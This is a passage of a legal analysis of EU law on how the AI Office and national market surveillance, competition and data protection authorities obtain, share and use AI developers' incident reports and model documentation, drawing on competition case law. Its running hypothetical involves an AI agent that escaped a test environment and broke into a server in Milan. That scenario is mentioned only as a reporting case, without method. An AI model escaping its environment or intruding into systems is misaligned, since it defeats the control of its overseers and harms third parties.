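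The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, took a similar approach in *Ships Waste Oil Collector B.V. and Others v. the Netherlands* in 2025. Dutch criminal investigators had passed on data from telephone taps to the competition authority, which used them in a price-fixing case. The court treated the transfer as a separate interference with the companies' rights that needed its own safeguards. It found that the safeguards were sufficient and that there was no violation, according to its summary, *Judgment concerning the Netherlands* (2025).

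Both cases involve secret surveillance, so the right to private communications applies. A developer that writes its own incident report has a weaker claim under that right, so the strict necessity test may not apply to the report. The developer's right to see the evidence and answer it is a general principle of EU law, and it should apply whenever an authority acts within the scope of that law.

### What the rule is

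The judgments do not establish a general principle that authorities may use a document only for the purpose for which it was first collected. In a case about the fruit importer Pacific Fruit, the Commission used documents that Italian tax inspectors had taken from an employee's home and office. According to Mondaq's *Commission can use cartel intel from agencies*, the Court of Justice held that no general rule stops the Commission from using such documents just because the tax authorities had obtained them for other purposes. Italian law governed whether the Italian authorities were allowed to hand them over.

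A limit on use therefore has to come from the procedure under which the first authority obtained the information. Where the procedure has such a limit, whether written or implied, the cases support these rules:

- Another authority may not rely on the information as evidence unless a law expressly allows it to.
- It may take the information into account in deciding whether to open a case, provided that it received the information lawfully and nobody went looking for it under a false pretext.
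- It must then prove the facts with evidence that it gathers under its own powers.

Even where the law allows an authority to use the material as evidence, the company must be able to see it and respond before the authority decides.

### Asking for the same document again

The third of these rules is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The polypropylene inspections that led the Commission to Dow also led it to ICI and DSM, two other chemical companies. On 13 and 14 October 1983 its inspectors took copies of planning documents and a paper called "Sharing the Pain". Weeks later the Commission inspected the same companies in a separate case about PVC, asked for new copies of the documents, and used those as evidence.

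ICI and DSM argued that this made Dow Benelux and Spanish Banks meaningless. The Court of Justice disagreed in its 2002 judgment on the PVC cartel. The Commission could not have moved its old copies from one file to the other, but it could request the documents again under a power that covered the second case. The Court reasoned that this put the companies in the same position as if the Commission no longer had the first copies. A document that an authority has already obtained does not have "absolute protection" against later requests.

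A second authority that is barred from using the information as evidence can thus obtain it again by sending the company one more letter, as long as the authority has the power to demand documents and the company still has them. The company may not learn what prompted the letter. The Commission has to tell a company what it is investigating, but not everything it already knows. Dow found out about the role of the 1983 inspections only after the written stage of its court case had ended.

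Under Spanish Banks, a national authority may not rely on the Commission's information even in its preliminary investigation. If it needs a judge's permission to search an office, it would therefore have to justify the search on other grounds. It is also unclear whether an authority could demand the developer's own copy of an incident report. The documents in the PVC case were business records that existed before any investigation, whereas a developer writes an incident report for a regulator. If a national authority could simply request a copy, the rule in Spanish Banks would have almost no effect, so a court might well refuse to extend the PVC judgment to incident reports. The right against self-incrimination could also protect passages that amount to an admission.

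### What a ban on leads would require

For real protection, a developer would also need a rule against authorities using its disclosures as a lead. The Court of Justice declined to create such a rule in Dow Benelux and Spanish Banks, so it would probably have to come from legislation.

In American criminal law, for example, prosecutors who compel a witness to testify under a grant of immunity may not use the testimony, or anything derived from it, against the witness. In Kastigar v. United States (1972), the Supreme Court required the government to prove that its evidence came from a legitimate source wholly independent of the testimony, which can be very hard. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified before Congress on live television under immunity, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions largely because the testimony might have influenced witnesses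 at his trial.

An equivalent rule for AI incident reports would have to put the burden of proof on the authority too. Under the ordinary rules, a company that alleged misuse would probably have to prove it, because courts generally presume that officials have acted lawfully, yet the company cannot see what happens inside the authority. WebMindLicenses shifts the risk to the authority in one respect, because a court must disregard evidence if it cannot check how criminal investigators obtained it. But that concerns the evidence in the file, not what prompted someone to look for it.

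To meet the burden, an authority would need a dated record of what it knew before the report arrived and a list of everyone who had read the report. It would be safest to give the case to people who had not read it, but this is difficult in a small regulator and can fail even in a large one. In the Court of Justice case *Samenwerkende Elektriciteits-Produktiebedrijven (SEP) NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1994), SEP pointed out, and the Commission did not dispute, that the Dutch economics ministry moved officials abruptly from competition cases to other departments and that its senior officials coordinated competition policy with energy policy.

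A ban on using disclosures as leads would also give developers a reason to report too much. A company could put every embarrassing fact it knew into an incident report and then make each authority prove that it had learned of those facts elsewhere. The ban would therefore need to cover only some facts, for example those that explain the incident.

In the SEP case, the Court of Justice found that limits on how authorities could use information did not protect a company enough. SEP, a Dutch electricity company, had bought gas from the Norwegian supplier Statoil, and the Commission demanded the contract. SEP feared that the Commission would send a copy to the Dutch ministry, which also oversaw Gasunie, Statoil's state-backed competitor. The lower court had considered the limits in Regulation 17 sufficient, but the Court of Justice reasoned that officials who had read Statoil's terms could not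 be made to disregard them when they decided Gasunie's commercial policy.

The Court concluded that the company had to be protected before the transfer. If a company makes a relevant claim that a document contains business secrets which particular national authorities should not see, the Commission must give a reasoned decision before sending them the document, and the company must have a chance to challenge that decision in court. SEP still had to give the Commission the contract. The right to contest a transfer may protect a developer better than any rule on use, but it covers business secrets, not facts that are merely incriminating. The developer also has to claim business secrecy before the document leaves the Commission.

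### From competition law to the AI Act

No court has applied these cases to the AI Act. *Prohibition of the use of evidence* (Schneider, 2023) finds that different areas of EU law treat unlawfully obtained evidence differently because the rules exist for different reasons, so the competition cases may not fully apply to the AI Act.

The strongest argument for carrying them over comes from the part of Spanish Banks about the notification form. The regulation in that case expressly limited the use of one kind of information but not another, and the Court refused to treat the omission as a decision to withhold protection. The AI Act has had the same pattern since July 2026, with an express limit in Article 75a(8) but none for models. Professional secrecy and the rights of the defence also bind the Commission whatever law it is enforcing. A request under Article 91 must state its purpose and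 legal basis, as a request under Regulation 17 did.

But the analogy is weaker in two respects. Companies that notified an agreement got immunity from fines, while developers get nothing comparable for reporting an incident. The notification form also named only the Commission as a recipient, whereas the AI Act names national authorities as possible recipients of model documentation and, where appropriate, of incident reports. A developer would struggle to argue that it didn't expect national authorities to read these documents, though it could still object to their use outside the AI Act.

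The exception for an "express provision" also matters more under the AI Act than it did under Regulation 17. The Act has several provisions on passing information to other authorities, and each raises the question of whether an authority that may receive a document may also rely on it. In Spanish Banks it could not, even though Regulation 17 required the Commission to send the documents. The answer could differ where the AI Act gives an authority access so that it can do its own job, as Article 77 does for bodies that protect fundamental rights.

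A court would probably apply the bar on use as evidence to answers that the Commission obtains under Article 91, and might extend it to incident reports. It would almost certainly let a lawful recipient use either as a lead. Spanish Banks no longer settles every question even in competition law, because Regulation 1/2003, which replaced Regulation 17, has its own rules on exchanging evidence among competition authorities.

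### The hypothetical file

Suppose the AI Office lawfully passes the whole file on the escaped agent to all four authorities.

The national competition enforcer could not cite the annex on the cloud deal, but it could request the contract itself, so the bar on using the annex as evidence would barely protect the developer here. A business-secrets claim before the transfer, as in SEP, might have helped much more, although the cloud contract would be much easier to protect from a commercial rival than from a regulator.

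The data protection authority is in a similar position with the logs, because it can ask the developer for the originals. The bar would matter if the developer had since deleted them under its normal retention policy. The AI Office's copy might then be the only one left, and the authority would need a provision allowing it to rely on that copy.

A market surveillance authority might not automatically be able to use information given under the AI Act as evidence under the same Act, because in Spanish Banks the Court treated national proceedings as separate even when they enforced the same law. The authority would be safer relying on an express provision, and Article 75(3), which covers model information for investigations of high-risk systems, is probably one.

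The prosecutor may hardly need the report to prove the break-in, because the company that owns the server has its own logs and can go to the police, as Hugging Face did. But the victim cannot supply the developer's account of why the agent escaped and what the developer's staff knew about the risk beforehand. That account would be the most useful part of the report for proving intent. If the developer wrote it only for the AI Office, a bar on use as evidence would also protect it better than the rest of the report.

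## How information reaches national market surveillance authorities

A national market surveillance authority can ask the AI Office for a developer's information, and in some cases the Office has to send it without being asked. Developers may also have to report incidents to national authorities directly. Each route has its own conditions, and the EU added several routes in July 2026. Once an authority has the information, national law largely determines whether it can be shared further, which matters because many of these authorities also enforce other laws.

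### Asking the AI Office about a model

Many AI products run on a model that another company developed. Suppose a German authority is investigating a tool that ranks job applicants. The AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company selling the tool will have to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. But the company only pays for access to the model and may not know how the developer tested it.

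Article 75(3), in the European Commission's consolidated text, covers this situation:

1. The authority makes "all appropriate efforts" to get the information about the model itself.
2. If it still cannot finish its investigation of the high-risk system, it sends the AI Office a reasoned request.
3. The Office replies without delay, and within 30 days at most.
4. The authority keeps what it receives confidential under Article 78.

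The Act does not define "all appropriate efforts". Presumably the authority would ask the company selling the tool and then the model's developer. It could not force the developer to answer, because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

The Office must supply whatever it "considers to be relevant" to whether the high-risk system breaks the rules. This gives it a lot of discretion, so it can leave out a commercial contract that has no bearing on the recruitment tool, even if the authority would like to see it. But the provision is not limited to particular documents, so the Office could take its answer from an incident report or its own tests of the model. If the Office doesn't have the information, it can demand it from the developer.

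Article 75(3) applies only to high-risk systems, although national authorities enforce other parts of the Act too. Since 2 December 2026, for example, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A national authority investigating such an app that runs on another company's model can't use Article 75(3) unless the app is also high-risk. It could instead use Article 88(2), which lets market surveillance authorities ask the Commission to use its powers over model developers where this is necessary and proportionate for the authorities' work. However, that article sets no deadline and does not expressly require the Commission to pass on what it learns.

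### Model documentation

*Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (ai-act-law.eu) names national authorities as recipients of model documentation, which seems to let them ask a developer for it directly.

Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), such requests go through the AI Office instead. Signatories provide documentation when the Office asks for it, either for its own work or at a national authority's request. Each request may cover only the items strictly necessary for the Office's tasks, or for the national authority's supervisory tasks under the AI Act. The main example is the one above, where one company sells a high-risk system built on another company's model.

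The Code is voluntary and cannot take away any right that Article 53 gives national authorities. Meta declined to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. But a national authority that wrote directly to a developer could not itself enforce the request under the model rules, so it would probably end up asking the Office.

The Code's *Model Documentation Form* has separate columns for the AI Office and national authorities. Some figures for national authorities are deliberately less precise:

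| Item | What the AI Office gets | What national authorities get |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the model | Number of parameters to at least two significant figures, such as 7.3 × 10^10 | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion |
| Amount of training data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure |
| Training time | Number of days, and days of use for each type of chip | A range, such as three to six months |
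| Computation used in training | At least two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 operations | The order of magnitude |
| Maximum input size | Yes | No |

These differences mainly protect figures that competitors would like to know, and do much less to protect a developer from other regulators. National authorities can get the same description that the Office gets of how the developer obtained its data, including whether it used data from its users. They can also get the same account of any measures to detect unsuitable data sources, such as those containing personal data that the developer could not lawfully process. The form recommends up to 400 words for that account, which a privacy regulator would probably find more useful than the exact number of parameters.

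The form also does not limit what the Office may send under Article 75(3). If the precise amount of training data were relevant to whether a high-risk system complied, the Office could supply it. Under the Code, requests can cover "any additional information" that a national authority needs for its supervisory work.

Developers of systemic-risk models also keep more detailed material. Under the safety chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), signatories keep descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after release. The chapter names only the AI Office as a recipient, so a national authority that needed this material would have to get it from the Office.

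### Incident reports on models

Developers of systemic-risk models have to report serious incidents to national authorities only "as appropriate", and the Act does not define when that is. Because the duty falls on developers, they have to judge first whether a report is appropriate.

The safety chapter of the Code replaces "as appropriate" with "as applicable", which could mean that a developer reports to a national authority only where another rule requires it. "As appropriate" seems to call for more judgement. For example, if an agent disrupted a hospital in one country, a report to that country's authority would seem appropriate even if no other rule required it. Under either wording, a developer might reasonably be unsure which national authority to contact about an incident with victims in several countries.

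A national authority that is on the list gets a series of reports. The initial report is due two days after the developer learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or ten days after it learns that the model was involved in a death. The initial report does not have to explain the root cause, so an authority that received only that report might not know why the incident happened. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of the resolution and must include a root cause analysis and any related patterns that the developer found while monitoring the model, such as data on near misses.

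The AI Office would filter information for relevance when answering a request under Article 75(3), but it does not filter reports that developers send directly to national authorities. The Code lets developers redact reports as far as other EU law requires, which could mean removing personal data from logs, but it does not provide for a shorter version for national authorities.

Another company may report the same incident. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities. If the recruitment tool failed because of a fault in the model, the company selling the tool might include in its report everything the developer had told it about the fault. The Code also asks developers to help users and companies that build on their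 models to report incidents, by telling them about direct channels to the authorities.

### What the AI Office sends without a request

The July 2026 amendments put some AI systems, such as ChatGPT, under the AI Office's sole supervision, and the Office must send national authorities several kinds of information about them. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Office's new powers have applied since 2 August 2026.

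The Office passes relevant information from incident reports on high-risk products to the country where the provider or its representative is based, even if the incident occurred elsewhere. Normally, Article 73 of the Act requires providers to report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred. If a product from a company based in Dublin harmed people in Poland, the Office would have to send the information to Ireland under Article 75(1a), but would not have to inform Poland.

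OpenAI and Anthropic both have subsidiaries in Dublin, so Irish authorities could receive a large share of this information. If an incident breaches rules that protect fundamental rights, the reporting procedure in Article 73 also involves the national bodies that enforce them, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*.

The Office must also send the home country's authority a copy of every information request it makes under Article 75a of the AI Act. This duty doesn't cover the answer, but the request itself can reveal a good deal because it has to state its purpose and specify the information required. An authority that read a request for "all records of users' conversations exposed between 3 and 9 March" would learn that the Office suspected a data breach around those dates. The Office must also tell the same authority before inspecting a company. It can ask national authorities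 to carry out inspections or other fact-finding on its behalf, in which case national officials collect the information themselves.

The broadest duty to share is in Article 75a(7). The Office may appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor these products, as well as experts and investigators from national authorities. It must share the information they obtain with "the relevant competent authorities of the Member States", even if no one requests it. The article does not limit sharing to one country's authority or to information relevant to a particular investigation. Because it does not define "relevant", the Office can probably decide which authorities need the information. Information collected under Article 75a may be used only for AI Act purposes, so it is less useful to an authority that also enforces other laws.

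The rules on progress updates about investigations are stricter. If a national authority has good reason to suspect that a product supervised by the Office breaks the Act, it can ask the Office to investigate. The Office has four months to say whether it will. If it goes ahead, it must report major developments and the outcome "without disclosing any confidential information". Recital 34 of the amending regulation gives examples of major developments, such as opening proceedings, imposing a fine or withdrawing the product from the market. The duties to pass on incident information and share monitoring results have no such exclusion, so the legislature probably expected national authorities to receive confidential information through them.

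None of these provisions requires the Office to tell the developer what it has sent. The developer may not find out later either. Article 75d(2) excludes correspondence between the Office and national authorities from a company's right to see the file, and the European Commission's implementing regulation has a similar rule for cases about models. There is an exception for information needed to prove an infringement.

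This makes it harder to challenge a transfer of business secrets before it happens, which the SEP judgment allows. A developer marking a document as confidential would be wise to ask for notice before the Office passes it on.

### From one national authority to another

Once one national authority has a document, authorities in other countries can ask for it. AI systems fall under the EU's general law on product surveillance, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which requires market surveillance authorities to cooperate and exchange information with each other and with the Commission.

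Article 22 of that regulation sets out the procedure for mutual assistance, and Article 75(3) of the AI Act copies much of it. An authority that cannot complete an investigation because it lacks information may send a reasoned request to an authority in a country where access can be enforced. The second authority has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant to whether the product complies, and must investigate if necessary to get it. It may refuse if the first authority has not shown why it needs the information, or if answering would substantially impair its own work.

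Article 75(3) also applies this procedure to the AI Office, with the necessary changes. So despite the 30-day deadline, the Office could probably refuse a request that is poorly justified or would seriously disrupt its own investigation.

Article 14(5) of the product surveillance regulation lets market surveillance authorities use any information, document or finding as evidence in their investigations, whatever its form. In an AI Act case, this article is a good candidate for the "express provision" that the Court of Justice required in Spanish Banks. It would be much harder to rely on in a privacy or competition case, because it is about investigations of products.

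### Delays to the high-risk rules

Several of these routes do little at present because they depend on a system being high-risk. The main high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.

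The postponement covers most of Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Strictly speaking, no system is high-risk under the Act until those dates, so an authority making an Article 75(3) request today would have no high-risk system to investigate. The same problem affects the transmission of incident reports on high-risk products under Article 75(1a).

Even after those dates, the new rules will not cover every older system. If a company lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. In 2028, a national authority could therefore find that the requirements it wanted to enforce did not cover a widely used recruitment tool. It would then have little basis under Article 75(3) for requesting information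 about the underlying model.

The other obstacle is that some countries were slow to choose the authorities that would do the work. Under *Art. 70 AI Act Designation of national competent authorities*, as published by ai-act-law.eu, member states had to choose one market surveillance authority as a single point of contact and publish contact details for their authorities by 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the recitals of the amending regulation still listed the late establishment of national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Without a working contact point, a country's authorities cannot easily ask the Office to investigate a product, because such requests have to go through the contact point.

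Incident reports on models, requests for model documentation, and copies of the Office's information requests do not depend on the high-risk rules. The Office may already be sending these copies in cases about banned uses or the labelling of AI-generated content.

### Authorities that enforce several laws

Governments often assigned market surveillance to bodies that already had other responsibilities. The AI Act leaves existing rights to exchange information in place, so national law helps determine what these bodies may share. Germany, Italy and Ireland have taken quite different approaches.

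In February 2026 Germany's federal cabinet approved a draft law that would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, the main market surveillance authority for AI. The agency already regulates telecommunications and energy networks, among other industries, and coordinates German enforcement of the Digital Services Act. The draft would give BaFin, the financial regulator, responsibility for some AI systems in finance.

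German competition law also has an unusually clear provision on information sharing. Section 50f of the Act against Restraints of Competition allows competition authorities, regulatory agencies and data protection authorities to exchange information, including personal data and business secrets, as far as they need it for their respective tasks. They may also use it in their own proceedings. It is uncertain whether the Bundesnetzagentur counts as a regulatory agency under this section when it supervises AI. If it does, it could share information from an AI investigation with the federal competition authority or a privacy regulator.

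However, Germany's section 50f leaves existing bans on the use of evidence in place. If EU law prohibits the competition authority from relying on a developer's answer to the AI Office, that prohibition still applies, but section 50f may let the authority read the answer and use it as a lead.

Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, has been in force since October 2025. It made the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) the main market surveillance authority and single point of contact, and gave separate roles to the Bank of Italy and the securities and insurance regulators. Article 20 requires the national AI authorities to coordinate and cooperate with other public bodies and independent authorities, and preserves the powers of the data protection authority.

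This general duty to cooperate does not specify what information the authorities may share or what the recipient may do with it. A company could plausibly argue that such a vague provision cannot override professional secrecy under EU law. The German wording is much stronger because it expressly mentions business secrets and use in proceedings.

The ACN can also use information without sharing it with another body. It is Italy's cybersecurity regulator and runs the national team that responds to computer security incidents. If an AI incident report described a break-in to a computer system, it could have reason to act under both AI law and cybersecurity law.

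Ireland spread the work more widely, designating 15 competent authorities by September 2025. They include the Data Protection Commission and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, which enforces competition, consumer and product safety law. In February 2026 the government published an outline of a bill to create a national AI office that would coordinate the authorities. With so many of them, it matters a great deal whether national law lets them exchange information only for AI supervision or for all their duties.

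When a competition authority is itself a market surveillance authority, rules on passing information between authorities may not apply. An official in the product safety team could tell a colleague in the competition team about a suspicious contract without sending any document outside the authority. Under Spanish Banks, the competition team probably still could not rely on the contract as evidence but could use it as a lead. An internal rule that kept the two teams' files separate would protect the developer more than a ban on sharing with other agencies.

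National law cannot remove a limit set by an EU regulation, so the limit in Article 75a would prevail over a German or Irish law allowing wider use. Information about models has no such express limit, so differences between national laws matter more, and authorities in one country could share the same incident report more widely than those in another.

### The hypothetical file in three countries

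Suppose the developer in the hypothetical file has its EU subsidiary in Dublin, its agent broke into a server in Milan, and a German company uses the same model in its recruitment tool.

The developer has to decide whether to report to the Italian authority, the ACN, as well as to the AI Office. A report to the ACN seems appropriate because the harm occurred in Italy. The ACN would then have the developer's account of a cyberattack on an Italian company, and cybersecurity law could also make it responsible for responding to the attack. If the developer sent the complete file, the ACN would also receive the cloud annex, which it would hardly need to understand the break-in. The developer could reduce this risk by putting the annex in a separate document and sending it only to the AI Office, and only if the Office needs it.

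The report does not automatically go to Ireland, because the duties to transmit incident reports and copies of requests cover AI systems, not models. But the Office might become concerned about the developer's own chatbot, which runs on the same model. If the Office then asked under Article 75a whether the chatbot's agent features had the same weakness, an Irish authority would receive a copy of the questions and could learn about the incident from them.

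Germany's Bundesnetzagentur might want to know whether the recruitment tool was safe. After December 2027, it could make a request to the AI Office under Article 75(3) if the tool were subject to the high-risk rules and neither the German company nor the developer could or would explain the risk. The AI Office might decide that little of the file was relevant, since an agent's escape from a test environment has little bearing on a tool that only ranks CVs. If the tool could also send emails or search company databases by itself, the account of the escape would be much more relevant. The Office would still have little reason to send the cloud annex, and it could probably describe the weakness without sending the logs.

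## How data protection authorities can obtain AI Act material

The GDPR lets a data protection authority demand information from a developer directly, but the authority has to know what to ask for. It could learn what happened and whose data was involved from an incident report in an AI regulator's files. The AI Act lets it see such material either as the market surveillance authority for some products or by asking a market surveillance authority for information under Article 77. Neither route gives it a clear right to the AI Office's files on models.

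### Data protection authorities as market surveillance authorities

Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, each member state must choose a data protection authority, or another body that meets the same conditions of independence, to supervise high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control, the courts and elections. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, recall that the EU's data protection bodies had advised a wider role in 2021, with data protection authorities as the market surveillance authorities for AI.

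A data protection authority that serves as a market surveillance authority can use every route open to other market surveillance authorities. Suppose a French company sells the police a tool for assessing evidence, built on another company's model. If France had made its data protection authority responsible for such tools, the authority could ask the AI Office about the model under Article 75(3) once the high-risk rules for these systems apply in December 2027.

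The July 2026 amendments limit this role. If a model's developer also sells the police tool, the AI Office supervises the developer, because the exceptions to the Office's powers cover systems that police forces provide but not systems they buy. The data protection authority would supervise only the police force using the tool. National authorities still supervise tools for the administration of justice, whoever develops them.

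If one authority enforces both the AI Act and the GDPR, its GDPR team could treat Article 77 of the AI Act as permission to read the authority's AI Act files, since it would be strange if the authority had less access to its own files than to another authority's. The team would still be wise to make the request in writing and record why it needs each document, in case the company later challenges the transfer.

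### Article 77 before and after July 2026

Article 77 covers national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights. The Act's preamble gives data protection authorities and equality bodies as examples. The European Union rewrote the rules on access in July 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows both versions.

| | Original text | Text since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | No stated limit |
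| Material covered | Documentation | Information or documentation |
| Role of the market surveillance authority | The body requesting access informs it | It receives the request, grants access and, where necessary, gets the material from the company |
| Cooperation | No general duty | Mutual assistance and exchange of information |
| Tests of a product | High-risk systems only | Unchanged |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 | Unchanged |

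Under both versions, the body must need the material to fulfil its mandate. The original version was due to apply from 2 August 2026 but never took effect, because the new one replaced it on 27 July.

The text in the Official Journal no longer confines access to high-risk systems. The legislature deleted the words "high-risk AI systems referred to in Annex III" from the original paragraph on access. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler had criticised the limit because general-purpose AI can also threaten fundamental rights.

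A data protection authority can probably ask about a chatbot or a banned image generator now, without waiting for the high-risk rules. A company could argue that the limit still applies, because Recital 36 of the amending regulation describes the change as clarifying the scope of cooperation, not extending it, and Article 77(3) still refers to "the high-risk AI system" when it lets authorities request tests. But it is hard to see why the legislature would have deleted the words if it meant to change nothing. The power to request tests also makes sense as a separate, narrower power, since testing a product is more burdensome than handing over documents.

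### Who decides what an authority needs

The amendments route data protection authorities' requests to companies through a market surveillance authority. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on this plan while it was still a proposal. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) read the original Article 77 as letting authorities send requests directly to companies. It welcomed a single point of contact as less work for companies, but warned that routing every request through one could be inefficient. Minutes of the EDPB (2026) show that its members adopted the opinion unanimously.

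The legislature followed some of their advice:

| What the EDPB and EDPS asked for | What the final regulation contains |
|---|---|
| Protect data protection authorities' independence and existing powers | Yes, in Article 77(1) and recital 36 |
| Make market surveillance authorities respond without undue delay | Yes, in Article 77(1a) and recital 36 |
| Stop market surveillance authorities from judging whether a request is necessary or proportionate | No |
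| Set out a workable procedure for cross-border requests | No, only a general duty to cooperate |
| Have the AI Office coordinate closely with data protection authorities when products put privacy at risk | No specific duty, but the Office must consult authorities involved in applying the Act "where appropriate" |
| Make the EDPB an observer on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where member states coordinate on the Act | No |

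The necessity condition could cause the most trouble. A market surveillance authority has to grant access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", and one condition is that the data protection authority needs the material. It could therefore refuse to hand over a commercial contract that seemed irrelevant to privacy. But it usually knows less than the data protection authority about what a GDPR case requires, and Article 77 protects the data protection authority's independence. The market surveillance authority could probably justify a refusal only if the request was plainly excessive. After a refusal, the data protection authority could still use its other powers to ask the company directly, as recital 36 confirms.

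Cross-border requests will probably be harder. Suppose a Polish data protection authority wants documents that an Irish market surveillance authority holds. The new duty to cooperate is not expressly limited to authorities in the same country, but it sets no procedure or deadline. The Polish authority could instead ask a Polish market surveillance authority to use the mutual assistance procedure in the EU's product surveillance law. That procedure covers information about whether a product complies with product rules, so the Irish authority could object that a GDPR case falls outside it.

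### Is the AI Office a market surveillance authority?

If data protection authorities cannot send Article 77 requests to the AI Office, they will have the weakest access to material on ChatGPT and the other widely used products whose developers only the Office supervises.

The wording favours the view that the Office has no duty to answer another body's request. The Act defines a market surveillance authority as a national authority, which the Office is not. Article 74(9) expressly makes the EDPS the market surveillance authority for AI that EU institutions use, but no article does the same for the Office. Article 75a(1) gives the Office "all the powers of a market surveillance authority", but answering a request is a duty, not a power. The EDPB and EDPS also seem to have pictured a different role for the Office, since they mention it in a footnote as somewhere a market surveillance authority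 might go for help in answering a request.

However, recital 33 of the amending regulation states that the Office needs "all of the powers and responsibilities" of market surveillance authorities when it supervises AI systems. The purpose of Article 77 also supports giving the Office these responsibilities, since no national authority can supervise these developers in its place. Article 75(1a) also applies most of the incident reporting procedure to the Office, including the duty to inform fundamental-rights bodies. A developer would reply that the legislature had to impose that duty expressly and made no such express provision for Article 77 requests.

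For products, the argument that the Office must answer requests seems slightly better, mainly because the opposite reading leaves a large gap. But a recital cannot override a definition, so the Office could refuse a request on respectable legal grounds. For models, the argument largely fails because recital 33 covers only the Office's supervision of AI systems.

A data protection authority may be able to avoid the question by asking the market surveillance authority in the developer's home country for material the Office has already sent it. This could include copies of information requests or, later, details from incident reports on high-risk products. Article 77 seems to cover both, because the national authority holds them under the AI Act.

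The copies of the Office's questions may be especially useful. Article 75a(8) allows information "collected" under Article 75a to be used only for AI Act purposes. On a literal reading, this limit does not apply to the questions, because the Office writes them itself. It does apply to the monitoring results that the Office shares with national authorities. A data protection authority could argue that access under Article 77 is itself an AI Act purpose, but a developer could reply that this reading would remove most of the limit's effect.

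Unlike the national authorities, the EDPS supervises the Office's own processing of personal data, so it can demand an incident file to check whether the Office is handling the logs lawfully. Under Regulation 2018/1725, it must also exchange relevant information with national data protection authorities as far as their duties require. But if the EDPS passed on the file for a case against the developer, the developer could object that the EDPS had obtained it to check on the Office.

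### Model documentation and incident reports

Article 77 now covers any information or documentation that exists "pursuant to this Regulation". On a literal reading, this includes the technical documentation for models required by Article 53 and the incident reports required by Article 55. Where necessary, a market surveillance authority must request material from "the provider", which the Act defines to include companies that develop general-purpose models. Article 53 also names national authorities as possible recipients of model documentation.

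There are good arguments against reading Article 77 so widely. Requests under the article go to the "relevant" market surveillance authority, and arguably none is relevant to a model, because only the Commission enforces the rules on models. The article also appears among the rules for supervising AI systems rather than models. Under the Code of Practice, a national authority can ask for model documentation only if it needs the material for its own supervisory tasks under the AI Act, so another authority's GDPR case would not be enough.

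A data protection authority's claim to a document probably depends largely on who already has it. If Germany's Bundesnetzagentur obtains a description of a model's training data while investigating a recruitment tool, the description becomes part of its file on a product it supervises. A German data protection authority that needs the description then has a strong claim to see it. The claim is much weaker if only the developer or the AI Office has the description, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have to request it for another authority's purpose.

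An incident report that a developer has sent directly to a national authority falls between these cases, because the authority holds the report under the AI Act but does not supervise the model involved. Under the original Article 77, the data protection authority would have had no right to the report unless the incident involved a system on the high-risk list. Under the new text it probably has that right, though a developer could still dispute which authority is the "relevant" one.

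### Incidents that affect fundamental rights

A right to request documents is of little use to an authority that does not know an incident has happened. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler worried about this because providers of high-risk systems must report incidents to market surveillance authorities but not to fundamental-rights bodies.

Article 73(7) of the AI Act partly deals with the problem. Serious incidents under the Act include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, as well as deaths and serious damage to property. When a company reports such a breach, the market surveillance authority must inform the bodies covered by Article 77. For example, if a company reported that its recruitment tool had exposed job applicants' medical records, the market surveillance authority should inform a data protection authority.

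The market surveillance authority must inform the data protection authority but does not have to send it the full report. The data protection authority can then request the report under Article 77, and it will know enough to make a precise request.

Article 75(1a) applies this duty to the AI Office, so the Office must also warn national bodies about such incidents in high-risk products it supervises. This is the clearest direct channel from the Office to data protection authorities, but the Act does not specify whether the Office should inform authorities in the developer's home country, those in countries where people were harmed, or all of them.

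The duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will do little before December 2027, and it does not apply to incident reports on models under Article 55. It also depends on how the company classifies the incident. A company that reports a breach of fundamental-rights law comes close to admitting to a data protection authority that it has broken the GDPR, so it has a reason to describe the same event as a technical failure if it can.

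### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

Where the AI Act has no rule on sharing, a data protection authority might rely on the general duty of sincere cooperation in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. The leading case on how this duty applies between different kinds of regulator is Meta v Bundeskartellamt, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2023.

In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Facebook from combining users' accounts with data about what they did on other websites and apps without their consent. It treated Facebook's terms as an abuse of a dominant position, partly because they breached the GDPR. Meta argued that only data protection authorities could decide whether a company had breached the GDPR.

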